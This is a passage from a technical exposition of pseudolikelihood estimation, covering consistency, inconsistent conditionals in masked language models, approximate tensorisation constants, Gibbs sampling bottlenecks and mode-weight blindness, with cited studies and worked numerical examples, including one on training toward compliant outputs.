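Besag turned the theorem into a method of estimation in 1975. Suppose we have T independent samples from an unknown distribution p, and a model q with adjustable parameters. The maximum pseudolikelihood estimator chooses the parameters that maximise

(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ)

where t runs over the samples, i runs over the positions, and x is the t-th sample. This is the average log-pseudolikelihood of the data.

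The method's main attraction is that it avoids sums over all outputs. Hyvärinen (2006), in *Consistency of pseudolikelihood estimation of fully visible Boltzmann machines*, applies it to a model of n variables that each take the value +1 or −1:

p(x) = exp(½ Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ) / Z

The weight mᵢⱼ controls how strongly variables i and j tend to agree, bᵢ tilts variable i towards one value, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z requires summing over 2ⁿ outputs. Z cancels in the conditional probability of one variable given the others, so computing that probability takes about n steps.

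To see why the method finds the right answer, take minus the log-probability as the loss. For each position, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[−log q(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ)] = E[−log p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ)] + E[KL(p(· | x₋ᵢ) ‖ q(· | x₋ᵢ))]

The first part does not depend on the model. The second is never negative, and is zero only if the model's conditionals match the true ones in every context that can occur. In the three-choice example, the third choice is "yes" with probability 0.8 after two "yes" choices. A model that predicts 0.8 there has an expected loss of 0.500, compared with 0.592 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.640 for 0.95.

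The true conditionals therefore minimise the expected loss. If only one distribution in the model class has those conditionals, it is the only minimiser. As the number of independent samples grows, the average loss approaches the expected loss, and the estimate approaches the true distribution, a property called consistency. Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*, add that under mild conditions the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times the data.

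The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The model class must contain the true distribution. Otherwise the estimator settles on the model whose conditionals fit best on average, which may differ from the one that maximum likelihood would choose.
- The conditionals must determine the distribution, through positivity or at least through a connected set of possible outputs.
- If the aim is to recover the parameters, different parameters must give different distributions. Hyvärinen requires mᵢⱼ = mⱼᵢ and mᵢᵢ = 0 for this reason. Neural networks fail this test, since reordering their internal units changes the parameters but not the outputs, although this does no harm if only the distribution matters.
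- The loss must be regular enough that its minimiser converges too. Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, gives several sufficient conditions for a Bayesian version of the method. One of the simplest is a convex loss with a single lowest point. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so training can also stop short of the minimum.

Hyvärinen fully proves that pseudolikelihood estimation is consistent for Boltzmann machines. At the true parameters the expected gradient is zero, because the error in the best prediction of one variable from the others is uncorrelated with each of them. The expected log-pseudolikelihood is also strictly concave, except in pathological cases that an explicit assumption rules out, so it has no other maximum. In simulations with five variables and 500 to 16,000 samples, the errors were almost identical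 to those of exact maximum likelihood, though the few variables and moderate weights made this an easy test. Hyvärinen also shows that contrastive divergence, which compares the data with the same data after a step of Gibbs sampling, has the same expected updates for this model as gradient ascent on the pseudolikelihood, up to a constant factor.

In safety training, a model can put probability outside the target's set of possible outputs, even when that set is connected. Suppose a developer tries to remove violations by fitting a twenty-choice model by pseudolikelihood to compliant outputs only. Every context in the loss comes from an output with at most ten "yes" choices, and one edit to such an output gives at most eleven, so outputs with twelve or more never enter the calculation. A model could match every conditional in the data perfectly, give probability zero to outputs with exactly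 eleven "yes" choices, and still write nineteen half the time. More data would not help. Maximum likelihood on the same data would penalise this, because any probability the model gives to violations lowers the probability of the compliant outputs.

### Conditionals that fit no joint distribution

So far, the conditionals have all come from a single joint distribution. If a model learns its conditionals separately, they may not fit any joint distribution. Suppose an output consists of two binary choices, where the first copies the second with probability 0.9, but the second is the opposite of the first with probability 0.9. In a joint distribution with these conditionals, each step around the loop from 00 to 10, 11, 01 and back to 00 would multiply the probability by 1/9, so 00 would have to be 6,561 times less probable than itself, which is impossible. Yao and colleagues prove that, when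 the conditionals agree on which outputs are possible, they fit a joint distribution if and only if the probability ratios multiply to 1 around every closed loop.

Masked language models such as BERT learn to predict blanked-out tokens from the text on both sides, but nothing in their design forces these predictions to be consistent with a single joint distribution. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the problem by counting. Three yes/no choices have eight possible outputs, so seven free numbers specify a joint distribution, but the model has to set twelve one-token conditionals. For twenty choices, a joint distribution has about a million free numbers, and the model has to set about ten million conditionals.

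Sana and colleagues tested 300 four-step loops in real text for each of five masked models. Each loop swapped two tokens in one order and then in the other. The relative probability of the final text differed between the two orders by a factor of about two on average, and the larger version of BERT did no better than the smaller one. Young and colleagues found that such contradictions also affect answers. When text in the same multiple-choice question was blanked out in two different ways, UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, gave different answers 14% of the time on average.

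Applying Brook's lemma to conditionals like these can give a worse joint distribution than assuming the words are independent. In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) used Besag's formula to build a joint distribution over pairs of neighbouring words from BERT's conditionals. On one set of sentences, its perplexity was 589, compared with 75 for treating the two words as independent. They then searched for the joint distribution whose conditionals came closest to BERT's, and its perplexity was 22. The conditionals therefore contained plenty of information about the pair, but multiplying ratios along one path was a poor way to extract it.

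The disagreement can also build up over longer texts. Taguchi (2026), in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, had two masked models score the same passages from left to right and from right to left. A model's two scores for a passage would be equal if its conditionals fitted one joint distribution. For LLaDA-8B, a masked model that can generate text, the median difference in log-probability was as high as 0.109 per token in one collection. Over a hundred tokens, a difference of 0.1 per token makes the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

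These contradictions come from the models' limited capacity and imperfect training, not from language itself. Kim (2026) proves in *Path-Dependent Denoising* that a model that had learned every conditional perfectly would assign a text the same probability regardless of the order in which it predicted the tokens.

Autoregressive models cannot have inconsistent conditionals. Young and colleagues point out that next-token probabilities have exactly as many free numbers as a joint distribution, so any set of them, even from an untrained network, defines one joint distribution. When Sana and colleagues ran their loop test on GPT-2 using the probabilities of complete texts, the discrepancy was exactly zero. The conditionals in the pseudo-semantic loss are also consistent because they come from the probabilities of complete texts. Taking them from a masked model would require less compute but lose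 this guarantee. Even with consistent conditionals, a local loss can fail to detect wrong mode weights. Cai and Shi show that this mode blindness occurs when every conditional comes from a single joint distribution.

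## How small local errors can hide a large global error

Training never gets a model's one-token conditionals exactly right. The theorem that the conditionals determine the whole distribution assumes an exact match, so it does not bound how far apart two distributions can be when their conditionals almost agree.

### The approximate tensorisation constant

Let p be the distribution that supplies the samples and q the model. Their local discrepancy is

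D(p, q) = Σᵢ E[KL(p(· | x₋ᵢ) ‖ q(· | x₋ᵢ))]

where i runs over the positions and the contexts x₋ᵢ come from outputs drawn from p. This is the amount by which the model's expected log-pseudolikelihood falls short of the best possible value, so pseudolikelihood training tries to make it small. The approximate tensorisation constant C(q) is the smallest number for which

KL(p‖q) ≤ C(q) × D(p, q)

holds for every p that is confined to outputs q can produce. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (2022) defines it in this form, with the discrepancies added up over positions. Some authors average over positions instead, which makes the constant n times larger for outputs of n tokens.

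The constant is a property of the model q, and the contexts are drawn from the data distribution p. Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022) point out in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* that this is convenient in a closely related inequality, because the learner knows q but sees p only through samples. Drawing contexts from p also means that errors in contexts p never produces do not count towards D.

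If the tokens are independent under q, the constant is 1. In that case the KL divergence splits exactly into one term per position, as *De Finetti-Style Results for Wishart Matrices* (2021) sets out:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ E[KL(p(· | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ‖ qᵢ)]

Here qᵢ is the model's fixed distribution for token i. The local discrepancy D has the same terms, except that p's conditional also depends on the later tokens. On average, this extra context never brings p's conditional closer to a fixed qᵢ, so each term of D is at least as large as the matching term above, and C(q) is at most 1. It is exactly 1 because the two sums are equal when the tokens are also independent under p.

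A similar identity holds for any autoregressive model if we compare next-token probabilities instead of one-token conditionals. The next-token discrepancies then add up to exactly KL(p‖q), however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Small local errors can hide a large global error only when training compares probabilities for each token given all the tokens around it.

### Two choices that nearly always agree

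The smallest example with dependence has two yes/no choices. Let the model q give 00 and 11 a probability of (1 − d)/2 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of d/2 each, so that the choices disagree with probability d. Suppose that d is small and the data are always 00. The model is badly wrong, since it produces 11 almost half the time. But when one choice is 0, it predicts 0 for the other with probability 1 − d, which is almost perfect.

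| Chance of disagreement, d | KL(p‖q) | D(p, q) | Ratio | C(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.799 | 0.211 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.703 | 0.020 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.694 | 0.002 | 347 | 500 |

The global error barely changes down the table, while the local discrepancy shrinks towards zero. The last column is larger than the ratio because C(q) must hold for every p, and data that are always 00 give a slightly smaller ratio than the worst p. A distribution that differs from q only by a slight shift of probability from 11 to 00 has a ratio close to 1/(2d), and no p exceeds that, so C(q) = 1/(2d). When d reaches zero, only 00 and 11 are possible, as in the earlier case, and no finite constant bounds the ratio.

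The twenty-choice model is far worse. Let p be the original and q the earlier version with the weight of the small mode cut to 0.001. Their KL divergence is 0.014, but the local discrepancy D(p, q) is only 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, so C(q) is at least 500,000. Pinsker's inequality and the definition of C(q) together imply that the total variation distance is at most the square root of C(q) × D(p, q) / 2. If the constant were 1, the distance would be at most 0.00012. The actual distance is 0.009, about 76 times as large. With a constant of 500,000, the bound rises to 0.084, the same as Pinsker's inequality gave before.

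### Gibbs sampling meets the same bottleneck

Gibbs sampling, also known as Glauber dynamics, starts from any output and repeatedly redraws the token at a random position from q's conditional distribution given all the other tokens. As long as single-token edits connect all the possible outputs, the distribution of the current output approaches q. The mixing time is the number of steps needed, from the worst starting point, to bring that distribution within a fixed total variation distance of q, usually 1/4.

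The local discrepancy controls how fast the sampler approaches q. If the current output has distribution p, then by the chain rule KL(p‖q) is the divergence between the distributions of the other n − 1 tokens, plus the average divergence between the conditionals at position i. Redrawing token i from q's conditional removes the second part and leaves the first unchanged. Since the sampler picks the position at random, one step lowers the divergence by at least D(p, q)/n, and so by at least a fraction 1/(n × C(q)) of its current value. With twenty independent choices, each step removes at least 5% of the remaining divergence.

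A small approximate tensorisation constant guarantees fast mixing, so a sampler that mixes slowly must have a large constant. Fast mixing does not quite guarantee a small constant, because, as Koehler and colleagues note, approximate tensorisation is somewhat stronger than the inequality that exactly characterises how quickly Gibbs sampling converges.

Conductance shows where a slow sampler gets stuck. The conductance of a region is the probability that one step leaves it when the starting output is drawn from q restricted to that region. In the two-choice example, the conductance of 00 is d. At d = 0.01, the sampler stays at 00 for 100 steps on average, and half of its departures lead straight back there. In the original twenty-choice model, the region of violating outputs has a conductance of about one in 9.5 million. A sampler that starts in this region will typically stay there for millions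 of steps, although violations make up only 1% of the distribution.

The conductance is low and the local discrepancy is tiny because the model almost never produces outputs with exactly eleven "yes" choices. The sampler can leave the region only from such an output, so it almost never crosses the border. By Brook's lemma, the conditionals around these borderline outputs also hold almost all the information about the mode weights, so a local loss almost never receives evidence about the weights on either side. Cai and Shi call this a low-flow bottleneck and prove that it can make the constant grow exponentially with the amount of visible context.

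### Predicting larger blocks

If single positions carry too little information, the obvious remedy is to hide several tokens and predict them jointly. Li and colleagues analyse this for masked models that generate text. Their loss scores the model's joint prediction of k randomly chosen tokens given the rest. It is ordinary pseudolikelihood when k = 1 and maximum likelihood when k is the full sequence length.

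Their first theorem is that increasing the block size k never lowers statistical efficiency. With enough samples, the error in the estimated parameters follows a normal distribution, and its variance in any direction is no larger for blocks of k + 1 tokens than for blocks of k. This is because the log-probability of a block of k + 1 tokens is the log-probability of one of them given the tokens outside the block, plus that of the remaining k given all the other tokens. A block of k already supplies the second part. The first part adds information that is uncorrelated with the second, so it cannot cancel any of it.

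The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, and it addresses the number of samples needed, not the amount of computation. A joint prediction of two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 already has 2.5 billion possible pairs.

A second theorem says how much efficiency a given way of hiding tokens can lose. It uses the Poincaré constant, a relative of the tensorisation constant with variances in place of KL divergences. Take any numerical function f of the output. Hide a random block, and measure how much f still varies when that block is redrawn given the rest. The Poincaré constant is the smallest P such that the total variance of f is at most P times this remaining variance, on average over blocks and contexts. Li and colleagues prove that

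Γ ≤ P × I⁻¹

where Γ is the limiting covariance of the masked estimator, scaled by the number of samples, and I is the Fisher information matrix. I⁻¹ is the corresponding covariance for maximum likelihood, which no sufficiently regular estimator can beat in the limit. The masked method therefore needs at most P times as many samples for the same precision. With two choices that disagree 1% of the time and one of them hidden at random, P is 100. The theorem also covers schemes in which the choice of what to hide depends on the text, so a designer could in principle hide together the tokens that are most closely tied.

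Both theorems describe the limit of many samples and measure errors in parameters. A third result covers finite samples and the distribution itself. Simplified, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

TV(p, q) < √[½ × C(q) × (L + e)] + √[V³ᴺ / (8δT)]

Here q is the trained model, L its average loss on the training data, T the number of training sequences, N their length and V the size of the vocabulary. C(q) is the tensorisation constant for the chosen blocks, averaged over blocks. The term e allows for the gap between training loss and expected loss, and grows with the complexity of the model class. (In the statement of the theorem the last term is under the first square root, but the proof puts it outside.)

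The bound shows what recovery of the distribution depends on, but it requires too many samples to be practical. The proof first compares the model with the empirical distribution of the training samples, then compares the empirical distribution with the true one. The second comparison needs many times more samples than there are possible outputs. For twenty yes/no choices, bringing the bound's last term down to 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10²² samples. Koehler and colleagues avoid this term in their bound for single positions. They show that the expected KL divergence is at most 2C × R, where C is the worst tensorisation constant in the model class and R measures how well the class can fit random noise at the given sample size. Reducing the sampling error does not remove C.

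Cai and Shi prove that a single finite constant can bound the ratio of global error to local error for all data distributions and models if and only if training hides the whole output with positive probability. If this happens in a tenth of the training steps, the constant is at most 10. But in those steps the model must score the whole output jointly, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood. Scoring each hidden token separately, as masked language models normally do, does not give this guarantee, because when no tokens are visible, the loss only measures how well the model predicts the frequency of each token at each position.

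### What the experiments measured

Li and colleagues checked the block-size theorem on Ising models, which are Boltzmann machines of the kind Hyvärinen studied. With four variables and equal amounts of data, larger blocks gave smaller errors in the estimated parameters. This held both for weak coupling and for coupling strong enough to produce two modes. With only four variables, everything can be computed exactly, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test whether large blocks are practical.

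Li and colleagues then tested samplers on ten variables, four of them strongly tied together, starting in the smaller of two modes. Gibbs sampling that redrew k variables jointly often reached the larger mode within 1,000 steps, and sooner for larger k. A sampler that redrew every variable at once, each from its own one-token conditional, never reached it. This hogwild scheme corresponds to drawing from the local distribution in the pseudo-semantic loss. They also prove that, if the tied group is large and its ties are strong, this sampler can stay stuck for a time exponential in the size of the group. Under the same conditions, redrawing a large enough block jointly reaches the larger mode in one step with high probability. A Transformer that fills in all positions in a single pass can only update them independently.

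Their largest experiment was in machine translation. A model with 67 million parameters started from random tokens and revised the entire translation four times, updating all positions in parallel. From German to English, it scored 33.49 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, against 33.50 for an autoregressive model. From English to German, it scored 28.61 against 29.54. The German-to-English gap was wider on BLEURT, a learned measure of quality, at 71.26 against 73.55. The parallel model also repeated a word by mistake at least twice as often.

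Li and colleagues interpret these repetitions as failures to model dependence between neighbouring words. When two adjacent positions produced the same word, they tended to attend to the same parts of the source sentence. The average total variation distance between their attention patterns was 0.13, compared with 0.23 for other adjacent positions. They did not attend to each other more than usual. This is consistent with the theory but does not test the constant, which nobody computed for the translation model. Translation is also a favourable case, because the source sentence determines most of the output's content and leaves few distinct modes.

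### Score matching has the same weakness

Score matching is the counterpart of pseudolikelihood for continuous data. It fits the score, the slope of the log-density at each point, instead of one-token conditionals. The score does not depend on the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so training avoids computing it. Koehler and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most the log-Sobolev constant times the average squared error in the score. The same constant governs how quickly Langevin dynamics, the continuous relative of Gibbs sampling, converges.

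For a density with two bumps centred at −a and a, score matching can provably have at least c × exp(a²/8) times the variance of maximum likelihood, for some fixed c above zero. Increasing a from 4 to 8 multiplies that lower bound by about 400. In a simulation with 100,000 samples, score matching did increasingly worse than maximum likelihood as the bumps moved apart.

They also trained a small neural network with 2,048 hidden units to match the score of a mixture of two bell curves. When the curves were close together, the network learned the distribution. When they were far apart, it learned the shape of each curve almost perfectly but gave them the wrong weights. Its loss was still close to the minimum because the score was right nearly everywhere the data fell, and only the score in the empty space between the curves determines their relative weights. The network trained on fresh samples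 for 300,000 steps, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation.

### A large constant is not proof of failure

C(q) covers every possible p, including many that a given training run would never encounter. A large value therefore removes the guarantee without showing that a particular model is wrong. In Koehler and colleagues' simulation with the same two-bump density, score matching failed only when the model had a parameter that could shift weight from one bump to the other. Without that parameter, it did nearly as well as maximum likelihood at every separation, although the density and its enormous constant were unchanged. The relevant constant in such a case is a restricted one, which covers only the distributions that the model class can represent.

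The twenty-choice model has the same split between errors in a mode's weight and errors in its contents. Suppose that q has the correct mode weights, but in its small mode each choice is "yes" with probability 0.9 instead of 0.95. The KL divergence and the local discrepancy are then both 0.0033. The ratio of KL divergence to local discrepancy is about 1 for errors in a mode's contents, compared with 500,000 for errors in its weight. A neural network can usually make both kinds of error, though shared parameters or a good starting point may keep the mode weights right.

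Score matching can be inefficient even when the constant is small. For a density with a single bump and a rapid ripple, Koehler and colleagues found that score matching estimated the size of the ripple much less accurately than maximum likelihood did. The density's slopes were hard to fit, although it had no bottleneck.

### Evidence from text

The closest measurements for language models are of related quantities, such as the influence of one token on another position. This is the largest change, in total variation, that replacing the token can make to the conditional distribution at that position. The largest total influence that the other tokens have on any one position is called α. Sana and colleagues show that if α is below 1, Gibbs sampling comes within a distance ε of its limit in at most n/(1 − α) × (log n + log(1/ε)) steps. Conditions of this kind also keep the tensorisation constant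 bounded. But α is about 14 in the twenty-choice model, because the probability that a choice is "yes" rises from 0.19 when ten of the other nineteen are "yes" to 0.94 when eleven are.

Sana and colleagues estimated α for BERT at different temperatures. Raising the temperature flattens the model's predictions, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Their estimate of α was about 1.04 at a temperature of 10 and 0.94 at 11, so the guarantee holds only at temperatures where BERT no longer writes coherent text. In practice, the sampler moved freely at much lower temperatures. At 1.4, the number of steps it took to drift away from the meaning of its starting passage grew in proportion to n log n, as the theory predicts for fast mixing.

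They also found a region that traps the sampler even at a temperature of 1. It consists of texts of 100 tokens in which at least 90 are exclamation marks. In all 200 texts they tested at the edge of this region, the next step was more likely to add an exclamation mark than to remove one, which implies that the time to escape grows exponentially with the length of the text. A sampler that starts from an ordinary passage may never go there, but a worst-case constant has to allow for it. (Strictly, BERT has no tensorisation constant, because its conditionals fit no joint distribution. These results describe the sampler.)

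Sheriff (2026), in *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing*, obtains a bound without any such constant. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and reveals several at a time. Sheriff bounds the KL divergence between the data and the generated text by Nε′ + ε, where N is the length, ε′ is the average error per token, and ε is the error from revealing several tokens as if they were independent. The errors only add up because training covers the contexts that generation passes through, from fully hidden to nearly complete text. One-token conditionals cover only the last stage, when the text is nearly complete.

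Sheriff proves that if the average influence of distant tokens falls exponentially with distance, the training data needed grows as a power of 1/ε′. For text, that power is in the hundreds, so halving the error ε′ could multiply the required data by more than 2¹⁰⁰. Sheriff also proves that this growth is unavoidable unless the data have further structure, which real text presumably has.

Sheriff found that in a trained masked diffusion model, influence fell exponentially on average when other context was visible, but not in the worst case. This average result is too weak to bound C(q), which has to hold for every p. Natural text does not fully satisfy even the average assumption, because the statistical dependence between two tokens, when no others are visible, falls only as a power of the distance between them.

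## What strong dependence does to pseudolikelihood

Tokens depend strongly on one another when the rest of the output nearly determines each token, so changing a single token usually gives an improbable output. Results on pseudolikelihood under strong dependence can seem to contradict each other because they concern different targets. Strong dependence can make the weights of separate modes hard to recover, and it can make pseudolikelihood estimates less precise than maximum likelihood estimates. But it can also help, as in one standard model where a single observation is enough to estimate how strongly the variables interact only if they interact strongly.

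### When the context gives the mode away

Cai and Shi analyse masked prediction that scores the hidden tokens jointly. Pseudolikelihood is the case with one hidden token. Their excess loss is the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value, and it extends the local discrepancy to any choice of hidden tokens.

Suppose that a model q has learned the contents of two modes perfectly but gives them the wrong weights. The KL divergence then splits as it does in a step of Gibbs sampling, whichever tokens are hidden:

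KL(p‖q) = KL divergence for the visible tokens + excess loss on the hidden tokens

The KL divergence for the visible tokens compares how often p and q produce each context. Training takes its contexts from the data, so this term is not part of the loss. If the context shows which mode an output belongs to, nearly all of the error is in this term, and the excess loss is close to zero.

In the twenty-choice example, let p be the original distribution and let q raise the weight of the small mode from 0.01 to 0.5. The total variation distance is 0.49 and KL(p‖q) is 0.637, which splits as follows:

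| Visible choices | KL divergence for the visible choices | Excess loss on the hidden choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.637 | 0.00005 |
| 19 | 0.637 | 0.00000001 |

When no choices are visible, the loss contains the whole error. Making one choice visible removes about three quarters of the error from the loss, and making nineteen visible, as pseudolikelihood always does, removes practically all of it.

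Bayes' rule explains the pattern. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.5 multiplies the odds that an output belongs to the small mode by 99, whatever the context. This makes a large difference if the odds were close to even, but hardly any if the context had already put them at one to 10²⁰. The one-token conditionals show the same thing:

| "Yes" among the other 19 choices | Probability of "yes", weight 0.01 | Probability of "yes", weight 0.5 | Frequency of this context at weight 0.01 |
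|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 | 37% |
| 8 | 0.05000 | 0.05013 | 1 in 600,000 |
| 9 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 1 in 9 million |
| 10 | 0.195 | 0.905 | 1 in 150 million |
| 11 | 0.937 | 0.950 | 1 in 59 million |
| 12 | 0.94996 | 0.95000 | 1 in 4.7 million |
| 18 | 0.95000 | 0.95000 | 1 in 265 |

As before, only the contexts between the modes depend much on the weights, and those contexts almost never appear in the data. The local discrepancy summed over the twenty positions is only 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, although the violation rate has risen from 1% to 50%.

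Cai and Shi prove that this happens under a condition they call mode pinning. Each mode must have a weight of at least some constant c₀, and any large enough set of visible tokens must almost always identify the mode. Precisely, there must be positive constants κ and c₁ such that, for every set of v positions with v above a fixed threshold, seeing the tokens at those positions in an output from one mode leaves the other mode with a probability of at most e^(−κv). Exceptions may occur with probability at most e^(−c₁v).

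Now suppose that training always leaves at least v tokens visible, with v above the threshold. Take any model that has the right mode contents and gives each mode a weight of at least c₀/2. Its excess loss is then at most

(6/c₀²) × e^(−cv)

where c is the smaller of κ and c₁. The permitted range includes a model whose weights are wrong by at least (1 − c₀)/2. For two equally common modes, an error of 25 percentage points can therefore persist while the excess loss shrinks exponentially as the visible context grows.

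Mode pinning is a demanding condition because it covers every large set of positions, including sets that happen to say little about the mode. A second theorem drops it. For a given context, let b be the probability that the output belongs to the first mode. The product b(1 − b) measures the remaining uncertainty about the mode, and is zero when the context settles the matter. Write U for its average over contexts and over the choice of hidden tokens. Cai and Shi prove that the excess loss from a wrong weight lies between two constant multiples of U × KL(p‖q), where the constants depend only on the range of weights considered. If the true weight is w and the error is small, the relation becomes

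excess loss ≈ KL(p‖q) × U / [w(1 − w)]

The denominator w(1 − w) is the value of U when nothing is visible, so the fraction of the error that appears in the loss equals the fraction of the uncertainty that the context leaves unresolved.

With more than two modes, the total uncertainty about the mode is not enough to tell whether the loss will detect wrong mode weights. Suppose there are three equally common modes, and the visible tokens always distinguish the third from the other two but never distinguish those two from each other. A model with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 then has no excess loss, even though much uncertainty remains. Similarly, a loss could be sensitive to the balance between two styles of prose but not to the balance between prose and code.

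### Correcting a wrong weight

Cai and Shi also measured how slowly training corrects a wrong weight. Their data had 63 binary variables and two equally common modes, one favouring +1 and the other −1. Each variable took the value its mode favours with a probability of about 0.9. The model started with the correct distribution within each mode but a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and gradient descent adjusted only the weight. The theory predicts that halving a small error takes log 2 / (ηU) steps, where η is the learning rate, here 0.1.

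When training always left 31 variables visible, U was 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ and the predicted half-time was 1.11 billion steps. After 100,000 steps, gradient descent on the exact expected loss had moved the weight from 0.4 to 0.400006.

They then changed a tenth of the masks to leave only one variable visible. One variable identifies the mode with 90% confidence, so the uncertainty under those masks is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Averaged over all the masks, U is 0.009, which predicts a half-time of 770 steps. Gradient descent on the expected loss took 776 steps, and runs on random batches of 512 samples took a median of 900. Even when only 0.3% of the masks left one variable visible, the half-time was about 26,000 steps.

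More data could not easily have replaced these masks. In a version with 1,023 variables, 511 of them always visible, Cai and Shi computed how many samples it would take for the average excess loss to equal one standard error. For a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, it would take about 6 × 10¹¹⁵ samples. Hiding every variable in one mask out of a thousand reduced that number to about 16,000.

These step counts are not forecasts for language models, because a neural network would have to learn the contents of the modes at the same time. The experiment shows that the error persists even when the optimiser is working properly, since the same optimiser corrects it quickly when the masks change.

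The remedy is to hide nearly all the tokens some of the time. Suppose a proportion π of masks leave only a few tokens visible, and those tokens leave the mode uncertain. Then a model with excess loss ε has a weight error of at most a constant times √(ε/π), again assuming it has the right mode contents. π varies widely between common training schemes. Some masked diffusion models pick the masking rate uniformly between 0 and 1 for each sample, which leaves at most one token of a 100-token text visible in 2% of cases. With a fixed masking rate of 15%, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰. Pseudolikelihood hides only one token at a time, and the equivalent of heavy masking in a local correction would be an edit much larger than one token.

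This guarantee also requires scoring the hidden tokens jointly. With separate scoring, mode blindness still holds, with a bound larger by a factor of at most the output length, but recovery may fail. Separate scoring would work in the twenty-choice example because the modes differ in how often each choice is "yes". Suppose instead that one group contains all outputs with an even number of "yes" choices and the other all outputs with an odd number, with outputs equally likely within each group. If at least two choices are hidden, each hidden choice is "yes" half the time in both groups, so scoring them separately gives no information about the weights. Ordinary pseudolikelihood recovers these weights with no loss, because the other nineteen choices are compatible with either group, and the conditional probability of each value of the last choice is the weight of the group that value would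 put the output in.

It is less clear how closely real text resembles the theory. Cai and Shi trained simple classifiers to tell Python code from English web text, and German from English, using varying numbers of tokens. The estimated uncertainty between code and web text fell by a factor of 183 from 1 to 1,024 tokens. In both comparisons, uncertainty fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens between 12 and 256 tokens, and a power law fitted better than an exponential. If the true uncertainty behaves like this, a long context weakens the signal about mode weights by a factor of hundreds, far less than in the artificial examples. But a better predictor would use clues that simple classifiers miss, so the true uncertainty may be much lower.

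### Precision compared with maximum likelihood

Even when pseudolikelihood is consistent, it can be less precise than maximum likelihood. The usual measure of this loss of precision is relative efficiency, defined here as the mean squared error of maximum likelihood divided by that of pseudolikelihood. A value of 0.5 means that pseudolikelihood has twice the mean squared error.

Van Duijn, Gile and Handcock (2009) compared pseudolikelihood with maximum likelihood on simulated social networks in *A framework for the comparison of maximum pseudo-likelihood and maximum likelihood estimation*. They used exponential random graph models, which give each possible network a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of ties. For these models, pseudolikelihood is a logistic regression that predicts each possible tie from all the others and treats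 the predictions as independent. It is identical to maximum likelihood if the ties really are independent. They fitted a seven-parameter model to collaborations among 36 partners in a law firm, simulated 1,000 networks from it, and estimated the parameters from each network by both methods. They repeated this with a model that had more transitivity, the tendency of people who share a collaborator to work together.

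| Quantity estimated | Relative efficiency, original model | Relative efficiency, more transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for ties | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Coefficient for transitivity | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Expected number of ties | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Expected amount of transitivity | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Pseudolikelihood estimates the coefficients, which describe how each tie responds to the ties around it, tolerably well, but it does badly on the expected values, which describe whole networks. Small errors in the coefficients can add up to a very different network. In some simulations, the pseudolikelihood estimates implied networks with extremely few ties when the maximum likelihood estimates were unremarkable.

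The standard errors were misleading too. Nominal 95% confidence intervals from pseudolikelihood contained the true expected amount of transitivity 57% of the time in the original model and 31% in the version with more transitivity. Intervals from maximum likelihood contained it 91% and 86% of the time. Schmid and Hunter (2023), in *Computing Pseudolikelihood Estimators for Exponential-Family Random Graph Models*, note that earlier studies disagree about which estimator is better but agree that the usual standard errors for pseudolikelihood are too small. They propose a correction that gives intervals with appropriate coverage.

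The comparison by van Duijn and colleagues does not cover the strongest dependence. They first tried a larger increase in transitivity, but the model then put too much probability on very sparse and very dense networks, so they chose a smaller increase that avoided this split into two modes. Each estimate also came from a single network of 36 people, which is a hard case. *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field* contrasts this single-network setting with typical applications in psychology, where researchers have many observations and the bias of pseudolikelihood is comparable to that of maximum likelihood.

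In some models, pseudolikelihood loses no precision at all. An example comes from the Ising model, here with a known pattern of interactions J between N variables, each +1 or −1:

p(σ) ∝ exp(½β Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + B Σᵢσᵢ)

The unknown parameters are β, the overall interaction strength, and B, a field that pulls every variable towards +1 if B is positive and towards −1 if B is negative. *Pivotal CLTs for Pseudolikelihood via Conditional Centering in Dependent Random Fields* (Deb, 2025) studies the case where each variable interacts with a growing number of others and the total interaction is nearly the same for every variable. If B is not zero and one of the two parameters is known, the pseudolikelihood estimate of the other has the smallest possible variance in the limit of large N.

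This holds for every positive β, so strong interaction does not by itself reduce precision. When each variable interacts equally with all the others, its conditional distribution depends almost entirely on their average. The full likelihood depends on the data only through the same average, so using the conditionals loses almost no information. The nonzero field also matters because it makes one mode dominate, so there is no balance between modes to estimate.

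### Estimating from one large observation

Deb's result concerns a single observation of many variables, such as one photograph or one social network. Consistency here means that the estimate approaches the true parameter value as the number of variables grows, not the number of independent samples. Consistency is harder to prove when the variables are dependent, and it may be impossible if they carry too little information about the parameter.

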